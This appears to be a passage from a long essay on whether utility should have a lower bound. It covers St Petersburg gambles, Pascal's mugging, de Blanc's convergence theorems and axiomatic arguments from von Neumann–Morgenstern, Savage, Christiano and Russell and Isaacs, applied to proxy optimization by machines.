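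Optimization can raise utility before lowering it. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), suppose the machine raises the first two attributes together and lowers the last two together, always using all the resources. Utility climbs from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1. A machine too weak to go past the peak would only raise utility. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for their model with bounded reward. For any limit on how much information about people's preferences a proxy can contain, however tight, some proxy within that limit improves on today's performance if the machine's capabilities are limited enough.

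The content example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does. The theorem requires resource use to rise with every attribute, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above 0. A diversity level of −3 would use as much of the budget as a level of 3, so the machine would gain nothing by pushing diversity below 0, even if it could. Utility would still end at 14.1, however low the minimums were. A conference reviewer of their paper had complained that its assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work", and the loss in this example is limited because resource use does not strictly increase.

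A floor and a physical limit can also operate together. Neth also gives the earlier example of happiness and beauty a floor, by squeezing true utility into the range from 0 to 1 with the function

1 / (1 + exp(−(x + y))).

When happiness and beauty both start at 3, optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness lowers utility from 0.998 to 0.986 if beauty can't fall below 0. This is about 1% of the possible loss. If beauty could fall to −10, utility would drop to 0.003, and the loss would be 99.7% of the possible loss. Utility has the same floor in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the physical limit on how far beauty can fall.

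If the physical limits are unknown, the expected loss can be infinite even though the loss is finite for each possible limit. In the exponential example without a floor, suppose the minimum of s2 is −1 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, −3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each time the minimum drops by 1, the loss grows by a factor of roughly 2.7 while the probability only halves. The case of −10 therefore adds about 21.5 to the expected loss, and the case of −20 adds about 463. These contributions keep growing, so the expected loss is infinite. With the floor of −1, the expected loss is less than 0.333 whatever the probabilities are.

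## St Petersburg gambles and Pascal's mugging as arguments for a bound

When the physical limit on a neglected attribute was uncertain, the expected loss was infinite, even though every possible loss was finite. Gambles like this have troubled mathematicians since 1713, and the oldest argument for bounded utility is that only a bound gets rid of all of them. Most writers discuss infinite expected gains, which bear on whether utility has an upper bound. To learn anything about a lower bound, we have to repeat the argument with losses.

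### The St Petersburg game

Flip a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars, so heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4 and on the third $8. The chance of winning 2^n dollars is 1/2^n, and the expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is more than any finite amount. Someone who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any price to play once, even though three games in four pay $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts.

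Cramér suggested that a sensible man would get no more pleasure from 20 million coins than from 10 million. This puts an upper bound on utility. Suppose no prize counts for more than 2^24 dollars, or about $17 million. The first 24 terms of the sum contribute $1 each and the later terms contribute $1 in total, so the game is worth $25.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed in 1738 that utility is the logarithm of money, so that every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, a prize of 2^n dollars has utility n, and the game's expected utility is

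1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + ... = 2,

which is the utility of $4 for certain. Bernoulli actually took the logarithm of the player's whole wealth, which gives somewhat higher prices. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to $10.95, and a millionaire up to $20.88.

### Why slower growth is not enough

But the logarithm has no upper limit, and in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that bigger prizes bring the paradox back. If the game pays 2^(2^n) dollars when the first heads comes on flip n, the first five prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and about $4.3 billion. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + ....

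The same construction produces a gamble with infinite expected utility for any utility function that has no upper limit. For each n, some outcome has utility of at least 2^n, and the gamble offers that outcome with probability 1/2^n. Every term of the expected-utility sum is therefore at least 1. The outcomes don't have to involve money, and each has finite utility.

If utility is bounded above, the recipe fails because past some n no outcome is good enough. Suppose the utility of x dollars is 1 − 1/x, which approaches 1 as x grows. The original game then has an expected utility of 2/3, the same as $3 for certain. Menger's larger prizes raise it to about 0.859, the same as $7.09. Prizes after the tenth flip, however large, can add at most 1/1,024 in total, which is the chance that the game lasts more than ten flips.

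Besides justifying silly prices, infinite expected utility can leave a better game ranked no higher than a worse one. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game whatever the outcome, so it is plainly better, but both have the same infinite expectation. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson note that any option with even a slight chance of leading to the St Petersburg game also has infinite expected utility.

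The break-even rule leads to similar trouble without an infinite sum. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* recounts, Robert Aumann objected that if utility had no upper limit, some prize would justify giving up a long and happy life for a gamble with a minuscule chance of winning the prize and death otherwise. Decision theorists call the willingness to take such gambles recklessness.

### The same game with losses

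Now let the player lose 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on flip n. The expected utility is

1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × (−4) + 1/8 × (−8) + ... = −1 − 1 − 1 − ...,

which is below every finite number. To avoid playing, one should accept any certain loss, however large. The bank in the original game is in roughly this position, and Paul Samuelson argued that for this reason nobody would ever offer the game. But people can face growing losses without anyone having offered them.

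An upper bound on utility doesn't help here. Suppose a gain of x has utility x/(1 + x), which is always below 1, and a loss of x has utility −x. The original game now has an expected utility of about 0.76, but the mirror image is still infinitely bad. The same problem arises even when a loss is very unlikely. Suppose the player receives a gain with utility close to 1 if the first heads comes within fifty flips, and loses 2^n if it comes later, on flip n. The chance of losing anything is less than one in a quadrillion, but the expected utility is still minus infinity.

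If a loss of x instead has utility −x/(1 + x), the mirror-image game has an expected utility of about −0.76. As with gains, slower growth alone would not be enough. Whenever utility has no lower bound, Menger's method can produce a game with an expected utility of minus infinity, using an outcome of utility −2^n or lower for each n. So if infinite expectations are a good reason to bound utility above, they are an equally good reason to bound it below.

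### Pascal's mugging

The St Petersburg game needs infinitely many possible outcomes, but a single outcome is enough to cause trouble for unbounded utility. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, which is still far smaller than 3^^^^3.

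The stranger is probably lying, but Yudkowsky worries that a standard way of assigning probabilities doesn't make the threat unlikely enough to offset the threatened harm. Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal learning, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 1/2^k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If the stranger's story took a million bits to describe, its probability would be about 1 in 10^301,030. That is still far too high to offset a number as large as 3^^^^3, which adds little to the length of the program because it takes only a few symbols to write down.

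Paying might also cause the deaths, but that possibility cancels the chance of preventing them only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, since 3^^^^3 multiplies any difference between them. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't pay, and he presented the case as an unsolved problem. He was concerned that an AI that followed the calculation literally would pay, because it would have no instinct that something had gone wrong.

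Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected gain, in days, is

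1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99.

Pascal gives the mugger his wallet because he has already agreed that his utility is unbounded and that twice as many happy days are twice as good.

An upper bound on utility would have kept Pascal from handing over his wallet. If nothing could be more than a million happy days better than his present life, then at his credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's promise would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But an upper bound would not help him against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people unless he hands over five dollars. If losing five dollars and each death both count as a loss of one unit, then at the same credence he should pay whenever the mugger threatens more than 10 quadrillion people. Only a lower bound can make it right to refuse however large the threat is.

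The floor also has to be high enough. If the worst possible loss is 10^12 units, the threat's expected loss is at most 0.0001 units and Pascal should keep his money. If it is 10^20 units, the expected loss could be as much as 10,000 units and he should still pay. So refusing at these odds makes sense only if the floor is less than 10^16 units below his current utility.

Killing simulated people may not be the best test of a lower bound on utility, because someone could hold that a person who lives briefly and dies is no worse off than one who never existed. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, uses a threat of torture, which avoids this complication.

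### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc proved that, for a certain kind of idealized agent, the trouble arises without any mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an unknown environment a number and gets a number back. The agent has already seen the results for a few inputs. Three assumptions do the work:

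- Every computable rule that fits those results has a positive probability.
- There is a positive lower limit on each rule's probability, which a program could calculate from the rule's position in a list of all programs.
- The utility of the outputs, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every input the agent has not yet tried fails to converge. The proof uses numbers that grow too fast for any program to keep up with:

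1. Put all programs in a list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n outputs. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often. If f stayed ahead from some point on, one could write a program that looked up its own place in the list and output a number larger than B allows there.
2. For each n, take the program that sets the record B(n) and build an environment from it. This environment agrees with everything the agent has seen, and its next output has a utility of at least B(n) in size.
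3. The probability of this environment is at least 1/q(n), where q is some computable function.
4. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1, in size, to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

If utility is bounded, expected utility always converges. A computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

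De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. He also treats positive and negative utility separately. In the table, having no limit means a program can find perceptions that guarantee utility beyond any given level.

| Limits on utility | Expected utility of every policy |
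|---|---|
| No upper limit | Undefined or plus infinity |
| No lower limit | Undefined or minus infinity |
| Neither limit | Undefined |
| Both limits | Finite |

If utility is bounded above but not below, the good possibilities add only a finite amount to expected utility, so every policy here has an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility therefore gives no reason to choose one policy over another, either when deciding whether to pay a mugger or in everyday decisions.

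De Blanc thinks the simplest response may be a bounded utility function, but he lists others, such as an uncomputable utility function or a smaller set of hypotheses. He is uneasy about making utility depend only on perceptions, which is like assuming that people care about seeing their families well rather than about their families. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility depends on states of the world, so the 2009 theorem doesn't apply to it directly. De Blanc says only that it may be possible to generalize the argument.

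The 2007 theorem depends just as much on its assumption about hypotheses. In the LessWrong discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, someone tries to refute the theorem by choosing which worlds are consistent with the evidence. The reply is that the theorem doesn't allow this choice, because every computable rule that fits the evidence must get a positive probability. Someone who gives some of these rules zero probability can avoid the conclusion.

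*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalized AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, to any continuous utility function, and proved that an optimal policy exists. This need not conflict with de Blanc's result. If only finitely many actions and perceptions are possible at each step, the set of infinite histories is compact, so any continuous utility function on it is bounded.

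### Other ways out

Bounding utility is only one way to avoid these conclusions, and several of the alternatives would remove the need for a floor.

**Finite resources.** Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because no bank has unlimited funds. If the bank has 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays out all of it after a long enough run of tails, the game's expected payout is only $41. But Hájek and Smithson's point applies again, because any chance that the bank can keep its promise makes the expected utility infinite. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as days in heaven.

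A physical limit on how much harm the world can contain would cap losses, just as a finite bank caps winnings. The expected loss would be finite if we knew the limit, but it might not be if the limit is uncertain, as with the uncertain attribute minimum.

**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** In 1777 the naturalist Buffon observed that a healthy man of 56 pays no attention to his chance of dying within the day, which mortality tables put at about one in 10,000. He proposed ignoring any probability that small. The St Petersburg game is then worth $13, and the version with losses has an expected loss of 13 units. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) similarly argues that people who maximize expected utility will needlessly, and with high probability, end up poor and close to death, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes.

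A fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities causes trouble when small risks accumulate. Half a million independent one-in-a-million risks add up to a 39% chance that at least one happens. Nicholas Smith therefore lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. He argues that a decision maker can't be required to be infinitely precise, so in each case there must be some probability small enough to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this only permits people to ignore small probabilities, so someone who took them into account and paid a fortune to play the St Petersburg game would not be irrational. Yoaav Isaacs has also shown that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

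Barrington (2022) raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Deontological decision theory*. People who ignore outcomes below a probability threshold become indifferent to how bad those outcomes are. If one in 100,000 is below the threshold, they don't care whether they run that risk of a bruise or of everyone's death. A floor on utility doesn't have this effect, because everyone's death remains much worse than a bruise at any probability.

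The mugger's case depends on Pascal's credence staying the same as the promise grows. Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that it should fall. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first, saying that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. Robin Hanson similarly suggested, about Yudkowsky's case, that few people can be in a position to affect a vast number of others, so the probability we assign to a claim of that power should shrink as the number grows.

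If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) describes the drawback. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10^100), and we give this a probability below one in a googolplex. Overcoming that doubt would take about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, more than anyone could ever take in, so we would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after watching him perform miracles. The probability penalty is much more reasonable for smaller numbers, since a claim about a quadrillion lives would need only about 50 extra bits.

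*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Yudkowsky's mugger gets nothing from people who have committed themselves to ignoring all blackmail, but that this policy does nothing about Bostrom's promise. An upper bound on utility handles the promise but not the threat, so combining it with the policy would deal with both muggers without a floor. The combination would still not deal with the St Petersburg game with losses, in which nobody is making a threat. A policy about threats also can't reduce the loss when a machine uses up a neglected attribute, because the machine isn't blackmailing anyone.

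### Whether the bound is an excuse

Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1970 that utility should be bounded because otherwise the St Petersburg paradox arises. A natural objection is that if a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, they don't become less bad because an infinite sum is awkward. Yudkowsky replies to such proposals that the utility function is "not up for grabs". On this view, people should look for a mistake in the decision rule or the probabilities before they agree to care about less.

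Keeping an unbounded utility function also has a drawback, which the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Lifespan Dilemma* illustrates. Someone with an 80% chance of a very long life is offered a series of trades, each making that life vastly longer in return for a tiny increase in the risk of dying now. If each trade lowers the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, accepting about 4.4 million of them reduces it from 80% to 1%. When utility grows without limit with length of life, long enough lifespans make every trade increase expected utility. According to the entry, rejecting the dilemma seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility maximization.

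The force of Yudkowsky's reply depends on what utility is. If utility measures the amount of goodness in the world, then adopting a bound to escape a puzzle looks like changing one's values for convenience. But if it only represents preferences among gambles, those preferences are the evidence for the function's shape. A person who maximizes expected utility and would refuse every mugger at some fixed credence, however large the promised payoff, already has bounded utility.

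But people who refuse every mugger may be ignoring small probabilities rather than maximizing expected utility. Choices at ordinary odds can help distinguish this from bounded utility. Suppose someone must choose between a serious harm to 1,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of the same harm to a million. Someone who counts every victim equally and ignores only tiny probabilities will choose the certain harm. Someone whose utility is already close to its lower bound at 1,000 victims will choose the gamble, because it offers an even chance of avoiding a loss that could hardly get worse. Anyone who finds that choice appalling has either no lower bound or a much lower one.

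## What the axioms of expected utility imply about bounds

The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging support a floor on utility only for people who share the usual verdicts about them. Another argument starts from the axioms that justify expected utility. If those axioms imply a floor, nobody can consistently use expected utility to weigh the risks of an AI system and also hold that there is no limit to how bad its effects could be. Whether the axioms imply a floor depends on which lotteries they cover.

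### What continuity requires

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, those preferences follow the expected values of some utility function. Below, pA + (1 − p)C denotes the mixture that gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
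- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C, for any lottery C and any positive p.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse. Both mixtures must give A and C positive probability.

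The first three axioms allow an infinitely bad outcome. Let A be today's world with an extra dollar for everyone, B today's world, and C human extinction. Someone who would refuse any chance of extinction in exchange for the dollars can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Continuity excludes this refusal, because it requires that the dollars outweigh some nonzero chance of extinction, perhaps one in 10^30.

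Continuity doesn't limit how bad outcomes can be. It requires only that each bad outcome be acceptable at some nonzero probability, and the break-even rule gives such a probability even if utility has no floor.

A stronger axiom would require that there be one probability small enough that a person would accept that chance of any bad outcome. This would directly imply a lower bound on utility, but anyone who thinks harm has no limit will reject the axiom, since it comes close to stating the conclusion. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) studies preferences that take several utility functions to represent, and shows that some continuity requirements make all of those functions bounded.

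### Infinite lotteries

The LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* stresses that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If we also admit every lottery with countably infinitely many outcomes, and rank all lotteries by expected utility, the continuity axiom requires utility to be bounded below.

1. Suppose there is no floor. Then we can build a St Petersburg game with losses, L, which for each n leads with probability 1/2^n to an outcome of utility −2^n or lower. Its expected utility is minus infinity.
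2. A is better than B, and B is better than L. By continuity, some mixture pA + (1 − p)L, with p below 1, must be better than B.
3. Its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−∞), which is minus infinity for every p below 1. Even a one in a trillion chance of L makes the mixture worse than today. No mixture that gives L any weight beats B, which contradicts step 2.

The argument for an upper bound is symmetric. If utility has no upper limit, some lottery G has an expected utility of plus infinity. G is better than A and A is better than B, so continuity requires some mixture of G and B to be worse than A. But every mixture that gives G positive weight has infinite expected utility, so none is worse than A.

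Both arguments assume that the person ranks L and G by expected utility, but the four axioms don't imply this, even if we apply them to infinite lotteries. The LessWrong post constructs an agent that satisfies all four axioms but doesn't always rank lotteries by expected utility. The construction treats lotteries as vectors, and since L is not a mixture of any finite number of outcomes, we can choose its value independently of theirs. We could give the outcomes utilities of −2, −4, −8 and so on, give L a utility of 5, and extend these choices consistently to all other lotteries. The resulting agent prefers L, which always ends in a loss, to staying with today.

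Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe a similar gap in the theory of fair prices. The number of coin flips up to and including the first heads has an expected value of 2. Someone can still price a gamble that pays this number at 5, for example, because no combination of it with fairly priced bets on bounded quantities guarantees them a loss. In *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023), the value of an act is its expected utility plus a similar extra term, called a bubble, which comes from the unbounded part of the act's utility. A further continuity axiom removes the bubbles.

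To exclude an agent that likes L, we need a dominance assumption: replacing outcomes of a lottery with better ones never makes the lottery worse, even if there are infinitely many replacements. Take the mixture with p = 0.999. Replace every outcome of L after the thousandth with today, and call the result L′. It has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of −1,000 or less. By dominance, L is no better than L′, so by independence the mixture with L is no better than the mixture with L′. The expected utility of the latter is at most

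0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = −0.001,

which is worse than today. If p is closer to 1, we keep more of L's outcomes before making the replacement. So the four axioms together with dominance imply a floor, without assuming that anyone ranks infinite lotteries by expected utility.

### Savage's seventh postulate

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His seventh postulate, P7, extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences. Roughly, if a person finds an act f no better than each of the possible consequences of another act g, then they also find f no better than g.

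Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage had not foreseen that his postulates imply that utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn and Savage discovered this later, and Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar system.

Fishburn's proof compares two acts of the St Petersburg kind. For losses, let f be an act with the same outcomes and probabilities as L. By reasoning like that above, f is worse than every sure consequence. Let g be the same act with its mildest loss replaced by today. Then g is better than f, because half the time it gives something better and otherwise it gives the same. But g is still worse than every sure consequence, including every consequence f could have. By P7, g is therefore no better than f, which is a contradiction.

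*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* traces the bound on utility in Savage's system to two features. The world divides into infinitely many events that each have positive probability, and every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act. Someone who wants to keep utility unbounded can therefore ask why a person should have preferences about all these imaginary acts. Wakker thinks Savage's mistake was to require such preferences.

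### Christiano's impossibility proofs

It might seem that the trouble comes from representing preferences by numbers, or from requiring people to rank every pair of lotteries. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proved that we can drop both assumptions and still get a contradiction. He considers a preference relation over all probability distributions on outcomes, and his weak version needs three assumptions:

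- Antisymmetry: it is never the case both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
- Dominance: if we have two lists of lotteries, and each lottery on the first is worse than its counterpart on the second, then a mixture of the first list is worse than the same mixture of the second.

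The proof works equally well with losses. Let D0 be today, and let D1, D2, D3 and so on be outcomes that are each more than twice as bad as the last. This means that D1 is better than an even chance of D2 and otherwise D0, that D2 is better than an even chance of D3 and otherwise D0, and so on. D0 itself is better than an even chance of D0 and D1. Now consider the lottery

M = 1/2 D0 + 1/4 D1 + 1/8 D2 + 1/16 D3 + ...

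We can regroup it, without changing the probability of any outcome, as

M = 1/2 (1/2 D0 + 1/2 D1) + 1/4 (1/2 D0 + 1/2 D2) + 1/8 (1/2 D0 + 1/2 D3) + ...

The lotteries in brackets are worse than D0, D1, D2 and so on, respectively. By Dominance, M is worse than the mixture that replaces each bracketed lottery with the corresponding D. But that mixture is M, so M is worse than itself.

The argument relies heavily on Dominance, so Christiano's strong version replaces it with Weak Dominance. This requires only that if every lottery in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture is too, and likewise for worse. To compensate, the strong version assumes Symmetric Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless sequence of alternately good and bad outcomes, each more than twice as important as the last.

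Suppose the outcomes have values of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on relative to today, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected value are

1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, 81/32, ...

If we pair each gain with the loss that follows it, every pair has a negative total, starting with −1/4 and −9/16. The lottery is then a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than today, so by Weak Dominance it is worse than today. But if we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain that follows it, every pair has a positive total, starting with 3/8 and 27/32. By Weak Dominance, the same lottery is then also better than today, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

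Christiano later became more willing to give up even Weak Dominance, so he added a proof that assumes indifference between today and any mixture of lotteries that are each exactly as good as today. In this proof, each outcome is exactly twice as important as the last. Under the first pairing, every pair is as good as today, so the whole lottery is too. Under the other pairing, the lottery consists of one gain and many pairs that are as good as today, so it is better than today, which contradicts the first result. The proof also needs transitivity and the assumption that an even chance of two unequal lotteries falls strictly between them in value.

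If someone accepts an upper bound on utility but no lower bound, the proofs that need ever larger gains don't apply to them, but the weak version still does. Christiano's worry about unbounded utility was partly practical. He wrote that he had tried to answer questions such as how bad it would be if unaligned AI took over the world, and had found expected utility unworkable when utility grew in proportion to population.

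### Choosing a sure loss

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) defends a dominance principle for infinite mixtures by describing what happens to a person who violates it. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger in another city offers her $100 and a ticket to a second, identical game in exchange for hers. The ride costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has already finished and paid $16. Her own game is still unresolved and so is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps her ticket and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever the second game had paid, so Lin was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

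The same argument works with losses. Suppose Lin must play a game in which she pays out instead, and the stranger offers her $100 to exchange it for another of the same kind. On arrival she learns that her game has cost her $16. Any known loss is better than an unresolved game, so she refuses the exchange and has again wasted $50.

Lin could foresee this and stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which foresight makes her pay to avoid information. In the version with losses, Lin will hear the result of the other game and can then take over that game for an extra $100. She knows she would accept, whatever the result, and she now thinks that would be a bad deal. So she pays $50 not to hear the result, although she could have heard it, kept her own game and saved the money.

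Russell and Isaacs argue that decision theorists criticize people for these same faults when they violate Savage's sure-thing principle. That principle says that if one act is better than another whichever of finitely many events occurs, it is better overall. Russell and Isaacs extend this to infinitely many events in their Countable Sure Thing Principle. They think that anyone who accepts the finite principle because it protects people from choosing sure losses, paying to avoid information or rejecting expert advice should also accept the infinite one.

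Vann McGee's earlier "An Air-Tight Dutch Book" (1999), discussed in the blog post *Trust in Bayes*, aims to show that someone with unbounded utility can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. For a simple example, suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Bet 1 loses 1 unit of utility if the first heads comes on flip 1 and wins 3 if it comes on flip 2. Bet 2 loses 4 on flip 2 and wins 9 on flip 3. Bet 3 loses 10 on flip 3 and wins 21 on flip 4, and so on. Each bet is twice as likely to lose as to win, but wins more than twice as much as it loses, so each is worth taking. Someone who takes all of them loses exactly 1 unit no matter when the first heads comes. An upper bound on utility doesn't prevent this if the bettor already faces ever larger losses, because the winnings can then be reductions in those losses.

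McGee's argument is weaker than Lin's story because it needs infinitely many bets. After any finite number of bets, the bettor still has some chance of a large win. *Trust in Bayes* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that paradoxes of a related kind can't arise if we approach an infinite set as a well-defined limit of finite ones. Russell and Isaacs add that when there are infinitely many strategies, each may be worse than some other, in which case choosing one that another beats is no great fault. Lin has only a few strategies, and staying at home is a perfectly good one.

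Still, Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utility must be bounded. Their principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects that are each at least twice as good, or twice as bad, as the one before, but it allows one outcome to be infinitely worse than another. For example, someone could compare lotteries first by the chance of extinction and use a bounded measure of everything else only to break ties. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that, given completeness and transitivity, the preferences that satisfy the infinite version of independence are those that, like this one, compare a series of bounded quantities in order of priority.

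A person who gives up continuity can therefore treat extinction as infinitely bad. But the principle rules out an endless series of finite harms, each twice as bad as the last. Theorem 2 requires such a series if "arbitrarily worse off" is to be a claim about gambles.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure what to think. They quote an example in which Methuselah says that he would prefer any chance, however small, of enough extra years of life to a guaranteed dollar. This preference seems reasonable, but it leads to the same trouble as Lin's preferences. They find similar examples about saving large numbers of people from harm even more troubling.

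### Keeping the lower side unbounded

The most conservative reply is to admit only lotteries with finite expected utility. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms that allow this without implying that utility is bounded. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) relaxed completeness in Savage's theory, and Wakker later proposed a more general method. He requires preferences over all acts with finitely many consequences and over any others we choose to include, provided that those satisfy truncation-continuity. This condition requires that an act worse than some simple alternative stay worse when we replace all its consequences below a low enough level with one at that level. A similar condition applies to very good consequences. Truncation-continuity excludes L but admits, for example, a normal distribution of utilities, which has no worst outcome but a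 finite average.

*Utility need not be bounded* compares unbounded utility to integration in mathematics. Some functions have no integral over the entire real line, but nobody concludes that the real numbers must be bounded. Likewise, if some lotteries have no expected utility, that may only show that expected utility theory doesn't apply to them.

This seems a fair reply to the axiomatic arguments, but it places strong demands on people's beliefs. In the two-attribute example without a floor, the expected loss was infinite when each further unit by which the neglected attribute could fall was half as likely as the one before. If each were a third as likely instead, the expected loss would be about 17.6. The expected loss is finite only if this ratio is below 1/2.718, and it's hard to see what evidence could settle whether the true ratio is. Giving even a 1% chance to a ratio of one half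 makes the expected loss infinite again. To keep utility unbounded below in this way, we have to give a probability of exactly zero to every hypothesis under which the expected loss is infinite.

One could go further and admit only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano objects that it is then unclear what unbounded utility would mean, since every decision would have a worst possible outcome. The worst outcomes could still get worse without limit from one decision to another. But then the parents of someone who might face any of those decisions would face infinitely many possible outcomes when deciding how to raise the child.

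A bolder reply is to keep all the lotteries and reject dominance for infinite mixtures. One might argue that the sure-thing principle was meant for gambles whose value lies between their best and worst outcomes, and so doesn't cover L, which is worse than anything it can lead to. This reply also leaves losses unbounded, but it requires accepting Lin's wasted journeys. Abandoning expected utility theory doesn't avoid the conflict either. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles whether or not one accepts the theory.

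In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes replacing expected utility with stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility and more likely to reach at least one. Unlike expected utility, this rule ranks L above a version of L in which every loss is one unit larger.

The rule doesn't rank many other pairs of choices. Suppose the losses in L are exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compare L with a certain loss of 10. L does better with probability 7/8 and worse with probability 1/8, so neither dominates. The rule by itself depends only on the order of outcomes, so squeezing utility into a finite range would change none of its rankings, and this is the main reason it permits unbounded losses. Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance does recover most of the ordinary judgments of expected utility if we are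 uncertain, in plausible ways, about how much value there is in the rest of the world. Distances between outcomes matter again once we add that uncertain amount to the result of each choice.

The most ambitious option is to extend expected utility theory itself to gambles such as L. Zachary Goodsell's "Decision Theory Unbound" (2024) is part of this project. Adding infinite values is not enough, because no sure outcome could be exactly as bad as L. An outcome worse than every finite loss would be worse than L, which always ends in a finite loss, and an outcome no worse than some finite loss would be better than L. Russell and Isaacs show the same for gains: no value that an outcome could have would be the right value for the St Petersburg gamble. By Christiano's strong proof, any extension that ranks all lotteries consistently, with gains and losses both unlimited, must also violate Weak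 Dominance.

An extension that limits only gains can keep a weaker form of dominance, which says that if each lottery in one mixture is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first mixture is at least as good as the second. It can do this by treating all lotteries with an expected utility of minus infinity as equally bad. But then a one in a trillion chance of L is exactly as bad as L for certain, so reducing that chance a thousandfold would be no improvement.

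## The price of a bound, and views that limit the good but not the bad

The axioms give people with preferences about infinite lotteries a reason to accept a lower limit on utility. But limits on utility also affect gambles with only a few outcomes, and some of the effects are hard to accept. These effects seem worse for a lower limit than for an upper limit, which has led some people to accept only an upper limit.

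### The devil's deals

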